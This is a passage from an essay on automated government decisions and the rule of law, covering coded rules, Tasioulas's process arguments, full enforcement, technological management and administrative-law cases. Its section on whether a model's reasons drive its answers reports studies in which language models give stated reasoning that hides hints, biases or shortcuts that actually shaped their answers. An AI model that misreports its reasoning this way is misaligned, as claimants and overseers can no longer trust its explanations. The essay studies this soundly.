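Defenders of automation can accept that people still hold discretion and argue that they should use it once, in writing, rather than thousands of times in private. A Dutch student who got less money because she could sew might never have learned why, and parliament could not have debated a rule that existed only in an official's head. If the agency had written "women receive 10% less" into its code, a reader could have found the line, and one successful lawsuit could have removed it for everyone. When the court rejected the coded rule on travel expenses, only one rule needed correcting.

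This argument holds only if people outside the agency can see the choice. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that agencies publish their decision trees and checklists online, and that parliament review how an agency will automate a new rule when the rule is introduced. They observed that Dutch politicians had approved the changes to regulations and the spending on computers, but had never openly debated whether to replace the clerks.

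The published rules must also include the rule the software actually applies. The analyst specified a count of nights, but the program counted registered adults, so a claimant who read only the specification would have expected to be paid. Her refusal letter needs to state that the household test decided her claim, or she will not know what to challenge. If she shows that the test is wrong, someone must have the power to change it. The agency may lack that power if its contract gives the vendor control of the code.

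A visible mistake can survive if the people who see it cannot stop it, as Robodebt's averaging did despite lawyers' warnings. Written choices are therefore easier to correct only when someone outside the agency, such as a court or an audit office, can examine them and force a change. Schmitz and Bryson add that staff who work with an AI system must be able to verify that it is working correctly. Bovens and Zouridis wanted claimants to be able to ask a member of staff to look at their circumstances, because even a well-made rule will not fit everybody.

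These conditions are easiest to meet with coded rules. An agency using a language model can publish its instructions, but the model's training determines much of how it decides cases. The agency could regain some of that control by testing the model on a thousand invented households to find out when it counts someone as living alone. An official could then choose the threshold and publish a rule that a lodger who stays three nights a week or fewer does not count. Parliament could question that official, but not the developer's engineers. This method works only for questions that somebody thought to test. In the remaining cases, the model's training would still determine who counts as living alone.

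## Does it matter how a lawful decision was reached?

Suppose the agency's tests work, and its model pays the woman with the part-time lodger exactly what the statute says. Volokh would judge a machine by its output, so for him nothing is missing. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas disagrees because he thinks congruence depends partly on how an official reaches a decision. On his view, a machine could get every case right and still fall short of the rule of law.

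### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas begins with a passage from Plato's *Laws* about two kinds of doctor. Slave doctors, who mostly treat slaves, learn by trial and error. They rush from patient to patient without explaining or listening, and prescribe "with all the arrogance of a tyrant". The free doctor looks for the origin of the disease, discusses it with the patient and his friends, and prescribes only once the patient has agreed. Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should have preambles explaining their point. Tasioulas applies it to judging, and thinks the slave doctor resembles a system that learns patterns from vast amounts of past data.

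Plato's speakers agree that the free doctor is better, but the passage does not compare how many patients each one cures. If the slave doctor cured nine in ten and the free doctor seven, many people would put up with the arrogance. Tasioulas therefore needs a reason to care about the method in law, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rule of law matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, which is their capacity to step back from their desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and follow their own judgment.
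2. Clear, public and stable rules respect this capacity because people can take them into account when deciding what to do.
3. That respect is incomplete if officials then decide on some other basis, even one that happens to give the same results. Congruence therefore requires an official to decide as she does because the law supports it.
4. Doing this fully takes someone who can explain the decision, answer for it, and stand alongside the citizen as another person guided by the same law. Tasioulas calls these values explainability, answerability and reciprocity.
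5. Machines lack rational autonomy, so they cannot fully provide them.

The third step is the most disputable. A clerk might grant every claim from people whose surnames begin with A to M and refuse the rest. If Ms Jones is entitled to the benefit, she gets it, yet most people would say that the clerk has not applied the law to her. The obvious objection, that he would wrongly refuse Ms Smith if she were entitled too, is about results. If surnames always gave the right answer, it would be harder to say what Ms Jones had lost.

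Tasioulas replies that people often care how a decision is made as well as how it turns out. Someone may want to choose her own spouse even if her parents, or a government data analyst, would choose better. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody lets claimants decide their own claims. But even with the infallible surname rule, Ms Jones has lost something, because nothing she could say about the statute would have changed the clerk's decision.

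### Four tests of an explanation

An official who decides because of the law can normally say so in a letter. Tasioulas raises four worries about whether a machine's explanation could do the same job, which amount to four tests:

1. An explanation exists. Sometimes even the engineers do not know why a system gave its answer, or the vendor keeps the reason secret.
2. The person can understand it. A printout of a million numerical weights is no use to her.
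3. It justifies the decision. Researchers found that one system trained to tell wolves from huskies was looking for snow in the picture. The snow explains the answer, but it does not make the animal a wolf.
4. It was the real cause. Anyone can write a sound legal argument for a decision that they or somebody else made on other grounds. Tasioulas calls this "a fool's gold version" of congruence.

Volokh anticipated the last problem. He wrote that an AI judge should give reasons supporting its result, and avoided saying that it should explain why it reached that result.

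Coded-rule systems can pass all four tests. If the code matches the statute, a letter that shows someone's earnings, the threshold and the subtraction gives a legal reason that actually produced the payment. Statistical systems usually fail the third test. Lex Machina, a service that predicts the outcome of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of judges and law firms. Its predictions may be very accurate, but a litigant who lost because of her law firm's record would have no legal reason for her defeat.

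Tasioulas first gave the argument in a 2021 lecture, before ChatGPT existed, and was thinking mainly of statistical systems. Language models produce explanations in ordinary words that cite rules and facts. Posner and Saran found no logical errors and no sign of fabrication in the legal reasons GPT-5 gave in the car accident case. Such an explanation is at least as good as most official letters on the first three tests, so the objection now depends mostly on the fourth.

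### Do a model's reasons drive its answers?

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text is not enough to explain an answer. In a faithful explanation, the stated steps must affect the conclusion and include every important cause. They describe an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a shortcut resembling a lookup table. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one instead.

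Researchers often test for this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. Another model then checked whether the written working mentioned the hint's influence.

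The models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of 10,276 such cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint said that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. In a 2025 study led by Yanda Chen at Anthropic, the rates were only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because his hints were more explicit. Grading the same answers by a different method raised his overall rate to 82.6%. These figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often any model acknowledges such influence.

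A rougher count of keywords gives a more worrying result for public administration. The hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its working and in none of its answers. A claimant normally receives only the answer, and an agency that discarded the working would lose the document more likely to disclose the hint.

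Tests with planted hints may also make models look worse than they are in ordinary work, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. That probably applies to a long benefit calculation, but it may not apply to a judgment about whether an applicant seems reliable, because the model can form that judgment without writing anything down.

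In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues studied judgments of that looser kind by having seven models decide on job interviews, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail at a time and looked for details that altered decisions but did not appear in the models' stated reasons. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when an application mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern in the first and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the second.

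Legal citations can be just as uninformative. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) told seven models to name the authority for each decision, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of answers. When the researchers kept the facts but asked about a different authority, such as the ban on torture instead of the right to private life, the verdict changed between 30% and 76.7% of the time in the human rights and US Supreme Court cases.

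The verdict did not always need to change, since a prison might violate both rights or neither. A cleaner comparison used a dozen confidentiality agreements for which the two questions had different correct answers. The models changed their verdict in 50% to 66.7% of these. But a model that gave the same verdict twice must have been wrong once, so the test also picks up ordinary mistakes. The models were also fairly small.

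The car accident experiment works as the same kind of test on a stronger model. Whenever a change of court reversed the correct answer, GPT-5's answer reversed too. The law evidently did cause the result in that case, and the experiment is better evidence of this than anything GPT-5 wrote about itself. So far, the fourth worry is weakest for strong models applying clear rules and strongest for loose judgments of character or risk.

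### Whether judges' reasons are the real ones

Judges often fail the standard that these models fail. In Spamann and Kloehn's war crimes experiment, the defendant's character shifted the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45 percentage points, but no judge mentioned it. A reader would have learned less about the real cause from those judges' opinions than from Claude's loan decisions. The hidden influence on the judges was also about twelve times as large, although the experiments are too different for an exact comparison.

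In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, the Chinese researchers Liu and Li (2019) found that serving judges who had been improperly influenced could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. In earlier experiments, reported in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) found that judges who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less biased. Delegating the writing, as judges do when clerks draft their opinions, made the bias stronger.

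A court in Shenzhen has adopted something close to that second arrangement. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) reports that the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises the text. This keeps a human in charge, but the model writes its reasons after the judge has decided, so they cannot have caused the initial decision. The arrangement also removes the work that made Liu's judges less biased. A court might do better on Tasioulas's fourth test if the model reasoned first and the judge checked that reasoning before reaching a view.

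If a claimant suspects that her religion counted against her, an agency that uses AI can at least delete her religion from the file and run her case again. A judge can only say that he would have decided the same way without knowing her religion, and he may be wrong even if he is sincere.

Tasioulas expects the objection that he compares real machines with idealised judges. He replies that human judges could at least live up to the ideal, which gives people something to hope for. That is a reason to improve the courts, but it is less help to someone choosing between a machine and the judge she will actually get.

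Justice Kristina Stern, an Australian appeal judge, is sympathetic to Tasioulas, but she points out in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that people accept jury verdicts even though juries give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the trouble with machines may therefore be the absence of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation. If so, better explanations from language models would not answer the main objection.

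### Answering for a decision

Better technology does less to address Tasioulas's argument about answerability than the rest of his case. A judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to the claim that this particular decision is the lawful one. The losing party can hold her to all three commitments. Tasioulas thinks people value this even when they are sure the judge is wrong, which is one reason they want a court hearing when they expect to lose. He argues that a machine cannot commit itself to anything because it cannot reflect on whether the law deserves its allegiance.

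He supports this with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of AI as a means of pursuing whatever goal it is given. That describes a patent predictor well, but a language model can discuss at length whether a goal is worth pursuing, and may refuse a request on moral grounds. This may be commitment or only resemble it, but it is no longer obvious that a model cannot commit itself. Even if it could, the loser could not vote it out, sue it or make it explain itself to a parliamentary committee.

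Tasioulas quotes Volokh's reply that a judge's oath and sense of responsibility are valuable but "are means to an end", namely fair and sound results at a reasonable cost. On this view, if machines produce better results, the oath is no longer needed. Volokh is surely right about much of the value of oaths. But his view implies that a defendant who gets the right sentence has no good reason to also want a person to take responsibility for jailing her. This is hard to believe when the penalty is prison, though easier when it is a parking fine.

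Another reply is that people remain answerable for automated decisions, because people designed the system and chose to use it. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" but thinks answering for a system differs from answering for a decision. The analyst who chose four nights a week as the test of a shared household can defend that number. But if the claimant asks why the agency refused her, the analyst, who had never heard of her case, can only say that the rule covered it. A judge who ruled against her would have considered her case and decided that she should lose.

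The difference is real, but most people who deal with a government agency get neither. They get a form letter, perhaps unsigned, from an office where nobody remembers the file. Katz and Zamir (2025) note in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* that many judicial decisions also come without detailed reasons, and some without any. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Pasquale (2019) argues that a responsible person must express the reasons for legal decisions in language. Yet he describes Americans' routine dealings with officials as ranging from annoying to cringe-inducing, and he has no objection to a chatbot that issues fishing licences.

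If a model that explains the refusal and answers questions replaced the form letter, the claimant would lose almost none of what Tasioulas values, because she never had it. She would lose a good deal if the model also replaced the tribunal where she could have appealed to a person. Tasioulas leaves room for this distinction. He writes about appeal judges, and he says in his abstract that the values of process do not by themselves rule out machines properly replacing judges in some contexts.

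### A right to be heard

Waldron's argument about hearings concerns what the person affected must be able to do, whereas Tasioulas's concerns what has to go on in the decision-maker. Waldron observed that when people complain that the rule of law is missing at Guantánamo Bay, they mean that prisoners cannot challenge the evidence before an independent tribunal, and rarely that the rules are unclear or change too often. He thought that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view that the tribunal must attend to.

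A language model can offer much of the outward form of a hearing. A claimant could speak to it for six hours in her own language, at midnight if she works days, and get a response to every argument, which few benefits tribunals can do. The hearings would still be a sham if good arguments never changed the outcome, and rerunning cases without the claimants' arguments would show whether they did.

An AI tribunal may be more likely to be swayed too easily than to ignore what people tell it. The hints in Young's experiment all pointed to wrong answers, and on average they changed between a fifth and almost half of a model's answers, depending on the model. A tribunal that gives way when somebody mentions a Stanford professor would most benefit people with confident lawyers. A hearing before a model would have little value unless the model could resist bad arguments as well as respond to good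 ones, and the models in that experiment, from 2025 and early 2026, did not do so reliably.

Some would say that even a perfectly discerning machine could not attend to a point of view, because it has none of its own. This is Tasioulas's idea of reciprocity. At a trial, the citizen explains how she tried to follow the law, and the judge shows how he is trying to follow it too. Tasioulas sees the jury as extending this relationship to ordinary citizens, which may be why it bothers people so little that juries give no reasons. People who share this view will think that no test of a machine's responses could settle the matter, while others will want to know what the claimant loses in practice.

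### What people find fair

Public opinion is some evidence of what people feel they lose when an algorithm decides, though it cannot settle whether reciprocity has value. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami, whom Tasioulas quotes, would herself choose an algorithm over a human judge, but she reports that the offenders she worked with preferred the human, even knowing that the human might make more errors.

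In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than the same proceedings before a human. A hearing and an understandable decision each narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances people found the AI proceedings no less fair than human ones. Participants doubted the machine's accuracy and thoroughness more than they doubted that it had let the litigant speak or understood her. That fits Volokh's view better than Tasioulas's, since doubts about accuracy should fade if machines prove accurate.

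In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson showed 9,000 people pairs of decision-makers for bail or bank loans, some human and some algorithmic, with different error rates. Respondents wanted much the same performance from both, but when performance was equal they tended to prefer the human. That preference came from a group who expected humans to do better in real life. A smaller group preferred the algorithm because they expected it to do better.

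When money is at stake, people may even prefer the machine. In an online experiment on redistributing earnings, reported in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), most participants chose an algorithm over a person to make the decision, although they rated human decisions more favourably. Nobody in these experiments had to wait eighteen months for a human decision, as a real appellant might, so the results are probably weak evidence of how many people would accept a long delay to get one.

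The most troubling result concerns a compromise many governments favour, in which software recommends and an official decides. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Adding a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation removed the fairness gap, even when the review was cursory, though the effect was complete only among white and conservative participants and partial among others. An agency could therefore win most of the public's trust by paying someone to spend two minutes on each file. The official who signed the claimant's letter would have hardly made the decision and could not explain it.

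## Is law that is always enforced, without exceptions, closer to the ideal?

Most speeding leads to no official decision, because nobody in government notices it. This seems to conflict with congruence, the requirement that officials enforce the law as published. If the published limit is 55 but the police ignore anyone driving below 60, the limit in practice is one that no legislature passed. Cameras that caught every breach would restore the published limit. But legislators wrote many laws expecting most breaches to go unpunished, and enforcing such a law fully can change it as much as ignoring it does.

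### A fine for one breach in a thousand

Suppose a legislature set the fine for speeding at $200 when the police caught about one breach in a thousand. An ordinary driver who drifts over the limit four times a day, 250 days a year, commits 1,000 breaches a year.

| | Breaches a year | Fines | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police catch one breach in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 on average | $200 |
| Cameras catch every breach | 1,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 |
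| Cameras catch every breach, and the driver avoids 99% of her old ones | 10 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Cameras catch every breach, and the fine falls to 20 cents | 1,000 | 1,000 | $200 |

Drivers would slow down, so nobody would pay $200,000. But a driver who became a hundred times more careful would still pay ten times her old bill. She would also find it hard to avoid the last few breaches. In the West Point speed-limit experiment, the car went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit.

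The legislature could cut the fine to 20 cents, which was the average cost of a breach under the old odds ($200 ÷ 1,000). This would be fairer in one respect, because full enforcement removes the luck in who gets fined. With one breach in a thousand caught at random, about 37% of these drivers would get no fine in a given year and about 26% would get two or more, although they all drove alike. But a charge of 20 cents looks more like a toll than a penalty, and some drivers would willingly pay it to arrive sooner. The legislature would have to decide again how much it minds speeding. Switching on the cameras and leaving the fine at $200 would in effect make the law much harsher without a vote.

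Major League Baseball faced a similar choice when it automated a rule that looks even simpler. A pitch counts as a strike if it passes through a zone over home plate, which the rulebook defines by the batter's body. *Inside Baseball* (Wang, Kamino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the league spent seven years deciding how its ball-tracking system should apply the rule. In practice, the zone had always been a mixture of the rulebook's definition and the umpires' habits, and the league deliberately set the system to enforce a zone that differs from the rulebook's. It also decided not to let the system make every call. Umpires still judge each pitch, and a team that disagrees can appeal to the machine until it has lost two challenges. In a 2024 survey by the league, only 8% of players and coaches and 23% of fans wanted full automation. A wrong call in baseball does less harm than a wrong decision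 about someone's benefits, so these preferences may not carry over to government. But the league had years to experiment with one rule, and a ministry that automated hundreds would face a similar choice about each.

### Equity and mercy

In *The right to break the law* (2023), Custers gives the example of a man who speeds past a camera because his wife is in labour beside him. The camera cannot take this into account, but a court can cancel the fine.

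Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that legislators have to speak in general terms, and that any general statement will be wrong for some case they did not foresee. He thought the judge should then decide as the legislator would have done if present. He called this *epieikeia*, or equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

Mercy is different because the offender has no justification. Suppose a man speeds out of carelessness and crashes, killing his own son. The law applies to him as its makers intended, but a judge might still reduce his sentence out of compassion.

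Immanuel Kant wanted to keep both equity and mercy out of the courts. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he imagined a servant whose yearly wage has lost much of its value by the time he receives it. The employer has paid the agreed sum, and the contract did not mention inflation, so a judge who awarded more would have to invent the terms. Kant accepted that strict law could be very unjust here, but he thought no court could put it right. As Tasioulas notes, Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard". Kant also thought that a ruler who pardoned a criminal committed the highest injustice, unless the crime was against the ruler himself.

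Kant had a point, since a less generous judge might decide differently for another servant with the same contract. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make a modern version of this complaint when they treat officials' freedom to depart from rules as a source of noise, or unwanted variation in judgments. Tasioulas replies that exceptions create noise only if there are no good reasons for them or officials cannot reliably recognise those reasons. If every judge excuses the man whose wife is in labour and none excuses a man who is late for golf, the outcomes differ because of a difference between the cases.

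Tasioulas keeps equity separate from the rule of law, and allows that a decision can depart from the law, and so breach congruence, yet be right all things considered. This view is sensible when a statute leaves the judge no discretion. But many statutes excuse anyone with a "reasonable excuse", and under those an official who refuses a deserving exception breaks the law. A court that publishes its reasons for excusing one driver also gives the next driver in his position something to rely on, so the exception becomes part of the general rule. Legislators can also write compassion into the rules, as they do when sentencing guidelines treat an offender's repentance as a ground for leniency. Exceptions offend the rule of law when an official could not explain them, or would not give them to the next person in the same circumstances.

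By that standard, a machine could in principle make exceptions properly. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), Lord Sales thought computer code was too rigid for equity, but expected that AI might one day recognise hard cases and either decide them or pass them to a person. Language models can now read the driver's letter and identify why labour might matter. But allowing a model to make exceptions may not be enough to make it do so. In the car accident experiment, GPT-5 followed the law every time, even when its instructions told it to consider sympathy.

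Some people will also lie to get an exception. If one fined driver in 10,000 had a real emergency and one in 100 was willing to invent one, an agency that accepted excuses by letter would receive a hundred false stories for every true one. A police officer at the roadside can check a driver's story by looking at who is in the passenger seat. A model would need evidence, such as a hospital record, and the agency would have to publish what evidence it accepts. The agency could then test the exception by rerunning the case without the emergency.

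Mercy is harder to automate. The political theorist Malcolm Bull, whose proposal Sales discusses, thinks people should program a capacity for mercy into machines because people are becoming vulnerable to them. But the programmer would have to specify when the machine should be lenient, and anyone who met those conditions could then demand leniency as a right. The law might be kinder, but this leniency would not be mercy in the usual sense of a gift that nobody is owed.

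### When nobody can break the rule

A camera that fines every speeding driver still leaves drivers free to speed and pay the fine, while a car that cannot go faster than the limit removes that choice. Roger Brownsword, a British legal scholar, calls the second approach technological management, which means using technology to make a choice unavailable instead of telling people not to make it. Tasioulas gives the example of a lender that disables a car after its owner misses a payment. Custers mentions software that keeps drones from flying near airports.

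The difference matters most in cases that call for equity. Suppose a mother misses a car payment on Friday and her child has an asthma attack on Saturday. If a rule merely forbids her to drive until she pays, she can take the child to hospital and explain herself to a judge later. If missing the payment automatically disables the car, she cannot make the trip, and explaining herself later comes too late to help. The same is true if she did pay and the bank lost the record.

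Technological management also fits badly with Fuller's view of people as responsible agents, which presupposes that they can choose whether to obey. A driver whose car prevents violations has no such choice. In *Lecture I* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines an online city called Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers have removed every forbidden option. Nobody there can steal or hit anyone, because any attempt fails. Lazar observes that a duty to obey the law makes sense only for people who could disobey, so the question of obedience never arises in this city. One can still ask what gives the designers the right to choose what people can do.

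No official in the city would ever overlook a breach, but this perfect record on congruence would mean little. Publicity, clarity and prospectivity matter because people have to know a rule before they can follow it, whereas a locked door works just as well on someone who has never heard of it. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether Fuller's principles can be applied to such an environment. Some of them plainly could be, since a government could publish a list of what its devices prevent and give notice before adding to it. This would help people to plan and to object, even though they no longer needed the information to comply.

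Governments have always used locks and walls, and few people think a fence around a power station insults their dignity. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, argues that a norm presupposes that people are really free to break it, and fears that people who never have to decide whether to comply will lose the ability to judge rules for themselves. But he accepts that this is a matter of degree. A driver can still take a speed bump too fast if she is willing to damage her car, while an automatic speed control gives her no choice. Even so, he finds it difficult to object to a device that stops a drunk person from starting a car.

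That device is easy to accept because almost nobody has a good reason to drive drunk. Where people more often have a good reason to break a rule, designers can include an override. The European Union has required speed-assistance systems in all new cars since July 2024, but drivers can override them by pressing harder on the accelerator. If the car also recorded the override, the speed limit would work like an ordinary rule, which drivers can break and then answer for.

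### Testing a law by breaking it

Kolt warns that AI agents able to detect and punish every minor breach would make civil disobedience against unjust laws impossible. They could also hinder lawful reform, because the authorities might punish people before their challenge to a law reached a court.

Lazar explains why this danger is new. He calls people's ability to resist law an "accidental virtue", a moral benefit that results from a practical limitation. No state has the resources to watch everyone, so it needs most people to obey willingly. It therefore has to tell them what the rules are, and it cannot stop a determined minority from refusing in public. A system that can secure compliance with few resources needs neither publicity nor consent. Lazar is writing mainly about online platforms, which control everything their users can do. A state has much less control over a street, although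 the protection this gives people shrinks as cameras and software improve.

The argument is stronger against technological management than against full enforcement. People who practise civil disobedience break a law openly, and often want the authorities to arrest them. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her seat on a segregated bus in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, the police enforced the law by arresting her, and a court fined her $10 plus costs. Her arrest set off the Montgomery bus boycott. She could still have protested if a camera had fined every passenger who refused to move, but a bus that locked its front seats to Black passengers would have prevented her protest.

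Full enforcement is a greater threat to people who break a law quietly. Thomas (2024), a legal scholar who argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its laws to the maximum, thinks that lax enforcement helped Americans change their minds about marijuana and homosexuality. People could try the drug and judge its harms for themselves. Gay couples could live together despite laws against sodomy, and their neighbours got used to them. Custers points out that many Western countries stopped enforcing blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them. Neither writer can show that lax enforcement caused the change, since changing attitudes may have caused the lax enforcement.

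An old argument for full enforcement is that it gets bad laws repealed. Ulysses S. Grant said in his first inaugural address as US president, in 1869, that he knew no better way to do it. If the police had arrested every college student who smoked marijuana, including senators' children, Congress might have acted decades earlier. The argument depends on the law hurting people with political power. Southern states enforced segregation strictly for generations without repealing it, because most of its victims could not vote. Full enforcement is therefore least dangerous in a democracy where the law burdens everyone, as speeding laws do, and most dangerous where a majority has made a law that burdens only other people.

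### Choosing whom to punish

The main reply to these worries is that lax enforcement gives officials arbitrary power. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that no agency can pursue every technical violation, so each has to choose which to pursue. If nearly every driver breaks the speed limit, an officer can lawfully stop almost anyone he likes. In Ferguson, Missouri, the US Department of Justice found that the police had used jaywalking laws this way. Black people made up 67% of the population but 95% of those charged with walking in the roadway. A camera that fined every offender, including officials, would remove the power to choose whom to charge.

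On this view, the remedy for a harsh rule is to change it. The legislature should lower a $200 fine that is too high, or raise a 55 mph speed limit that is too low. Everyone then benefits openly, including people the police dislike. When a defect affects every case, this is better than relying on officials not to enforce the rule. It works less well for cases legislators did not foresee, such as a driver whose wife is in labour, so a fully enforced law needs equity more than a laxly enforced one does.

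Thomas considers a more ambitious version of the reply, in which a place he calls Core City keeps only a minimal set of laws, such as those against murder and robbery, and enforces them to the maximum. He prefers Broad Society, which has more laws than it strictly needs and enforces them with restraint. One reason is that catching nearly every robber would require oppressive surveillance, even if there were few laws. He cites a Los Angeles police programme that contacted the people it was watching, directly or through friends and family, at least thirty times a week. He also thinks stricter enforcement would fall hardest on people who are already easy to catch, because executives can hide their part in a company's crimes and pay for good lawyers.

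These are good objections to enforcing every law to the maximum, but they count for less where detection is cheap and does not intrude on private life. A roadside camera need only record a driver's speed and number plate. Thomas recognises that Broad Society also has a weakness, because officials may show restraint mainly to people like themselves.

Officials with better technology can still treat people unequally. Kolt points out that whoever controls the enforcing agents could still decide which laws they enforce. A government that recorded every citizen's breaches but pursued only those of its critics would have far more arbitrary power than the Ferguson police, who had to find someone crossing the road first. It could reduce that power by publicly committing to an enforcement rule, such as fining every driver above 60 and none below. Drivers would keep some leeway, and a critic fined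 for driving at 58 could prove that the government had singled her out.

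## Can courts and legislation keep automated government under law?

A driver who can prove that the police broke their own published enforcement rule still needs a court that will act on the proof. Courts control officials through administrative law, which developed on the assumption that a person makes each decision. Scholars disagree about how well it works when software makes the decisions.

Cary Coglianese thinks existing law can accommodate most of the shift to automated government. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr examined whether agencies' use of machine learning would satisfy the main American legal doctrines. Congress may delegate power to an agency only if it supplies an "intelligible principle", and a machine-learning system cannot run without a precisely stated goal. Courts decide whether a procedure is constitutionally fair by weighing the person's interest,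 the risk of error and the cost of extra safeguards, so if a system makes fewer mistakes than officials, that would count in its favour. Judges already accept an agency's statistics if the agency chose and tested its method sensibly, and Coglianese and Lehr expected them to treat algorithms much the same way.

Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron are more worried. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), they argue that legislatures trust agencies with wide powers because agency staff have expertise and can respond to circumstances. If the staff hand decisions to software they neither understand nor control, that reason disappears. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, summarises their complaint as procedural, because automation can cut short hearings, statements of reasons, public participation and judicial review all at once.

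A dispute in Arkansas supports both sides. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, was cut from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not tell her why. Her case strongly supports Calo and Citron's argument. But a court stopped the state from using the algorithm under an ordinary rulemaking statute, because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The ruling did not settle how much care anyone should get, and the state remained free to adopt a similar formula after giving proper notice.

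### Permission to automate

Lord Sales told British government lawyers in November 2025 that an authority should first ask whether it has the legal power to decide by machine. Ministers may normally act through their civil servants, but that does not mean they may act through software, which the drafters of older statutes never considered.

Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an agency may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the agency neither discretion nor a margin of assessment, meaning latitude in judging whether a vague condition is met. A fixed fee can qualify, but a residence permit that depends on "exceptional circumstances" could not. German tax offices have been allowed to assess income tax automatically since 2017. If a taxpayer writes an explanation in a designated box on the return, however, the return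 goes to an official, which is a simple way to deal with facts that no programmer foresaw.

Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, considers section 35a out of date because its drafters had if-then programs in mind and it does not cover AI that prepares a decision for an official to sign. He also thinks the bar on discretion is too broad, because some discretionary decisions are so standardised that AI could safely help to prepare them, though a person should still do any real balancing of someone's rights. His first criticism is more serious, because an agency can avoid the section entirely by having an official approve what the software proposes.

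Permission to automate also does nothing to make the code lawful. Australia's social security statute already let computers make decisions when Robodebt began.

Australian courts have approached the problem differently, by asking whether a person actually made a decision. In 2014 the tax office sent Mr Pintarich, who owed tax and interest, a computer-generated letter saying he could clear the debt with a lump sum of about A$839,000. He borrowed the money and paid. The office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and that the official who had entered the details had never decided to waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented because he thought an agency should not be able to disown something it had presented to a citizen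 as its decision.

The rule that only a mind can make a decision helped the agency and hurt the citizen in this case, though people who dislike automated government might welcome it. It would also undermine the best kind of public advice system, in which the agency stands by what its model tells people. Kerr's approach fits Fuller's criteria better. A legislature can adopt that approach by making whatever an agency's software sends out binding on the agency until someone lawfully changes it.

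### What a court can find out

Challenging an automated decision in England is difficult in practice. The claimant normally has three months to bring the claim, and the court rarely hears witnesses or orders the government to hand over documents. Instead, it relies on the duty of candour, which requires the authority to explain the relevant facts fully and honestly. This works tolerably well when an official can say what she did and why.

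Sales would keep the basic principles of judicial review but change the procedure. The duty of candour should begin before the claim does, because a claimant who knows nothing about the system cannot show that she has an arguable case. Judges should be more willing to extend the time limit, admit expert evidence and let each side question the other's experts. If a vendor's code is commercially sensitive, the court can show it to a restricted group. Judges could also choose pilot cases when many claims involve the same software. If there are signs of a systemic fault, the authority should have to explain how the system works, because it holds the information.

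Shifting the burden of explanation is probably the most valuable of these changes. It would require agencies to justify a computer's findings, whereas the worst automated agencies had made citizens disprove them. It would also make it harder for an agency to settle one claimant's case quietly and carry on as before.

Sales is more cautious about letting judges decide whether a system is unfair overall. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that a policy is unlawful if it will plainly lead officials to treat a material and identifiable number of cases unlawfully, and it did not want judges weighing statistics about unacceptable risk. This test may suit coded rules well. Anyone who reads a line of code that averages annual pay can see that it will wrong people who worked for only part of the year. A claimant could not identify the affected group in this way if a language model were wrong in 3%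 of cases for no reason anyone could find.

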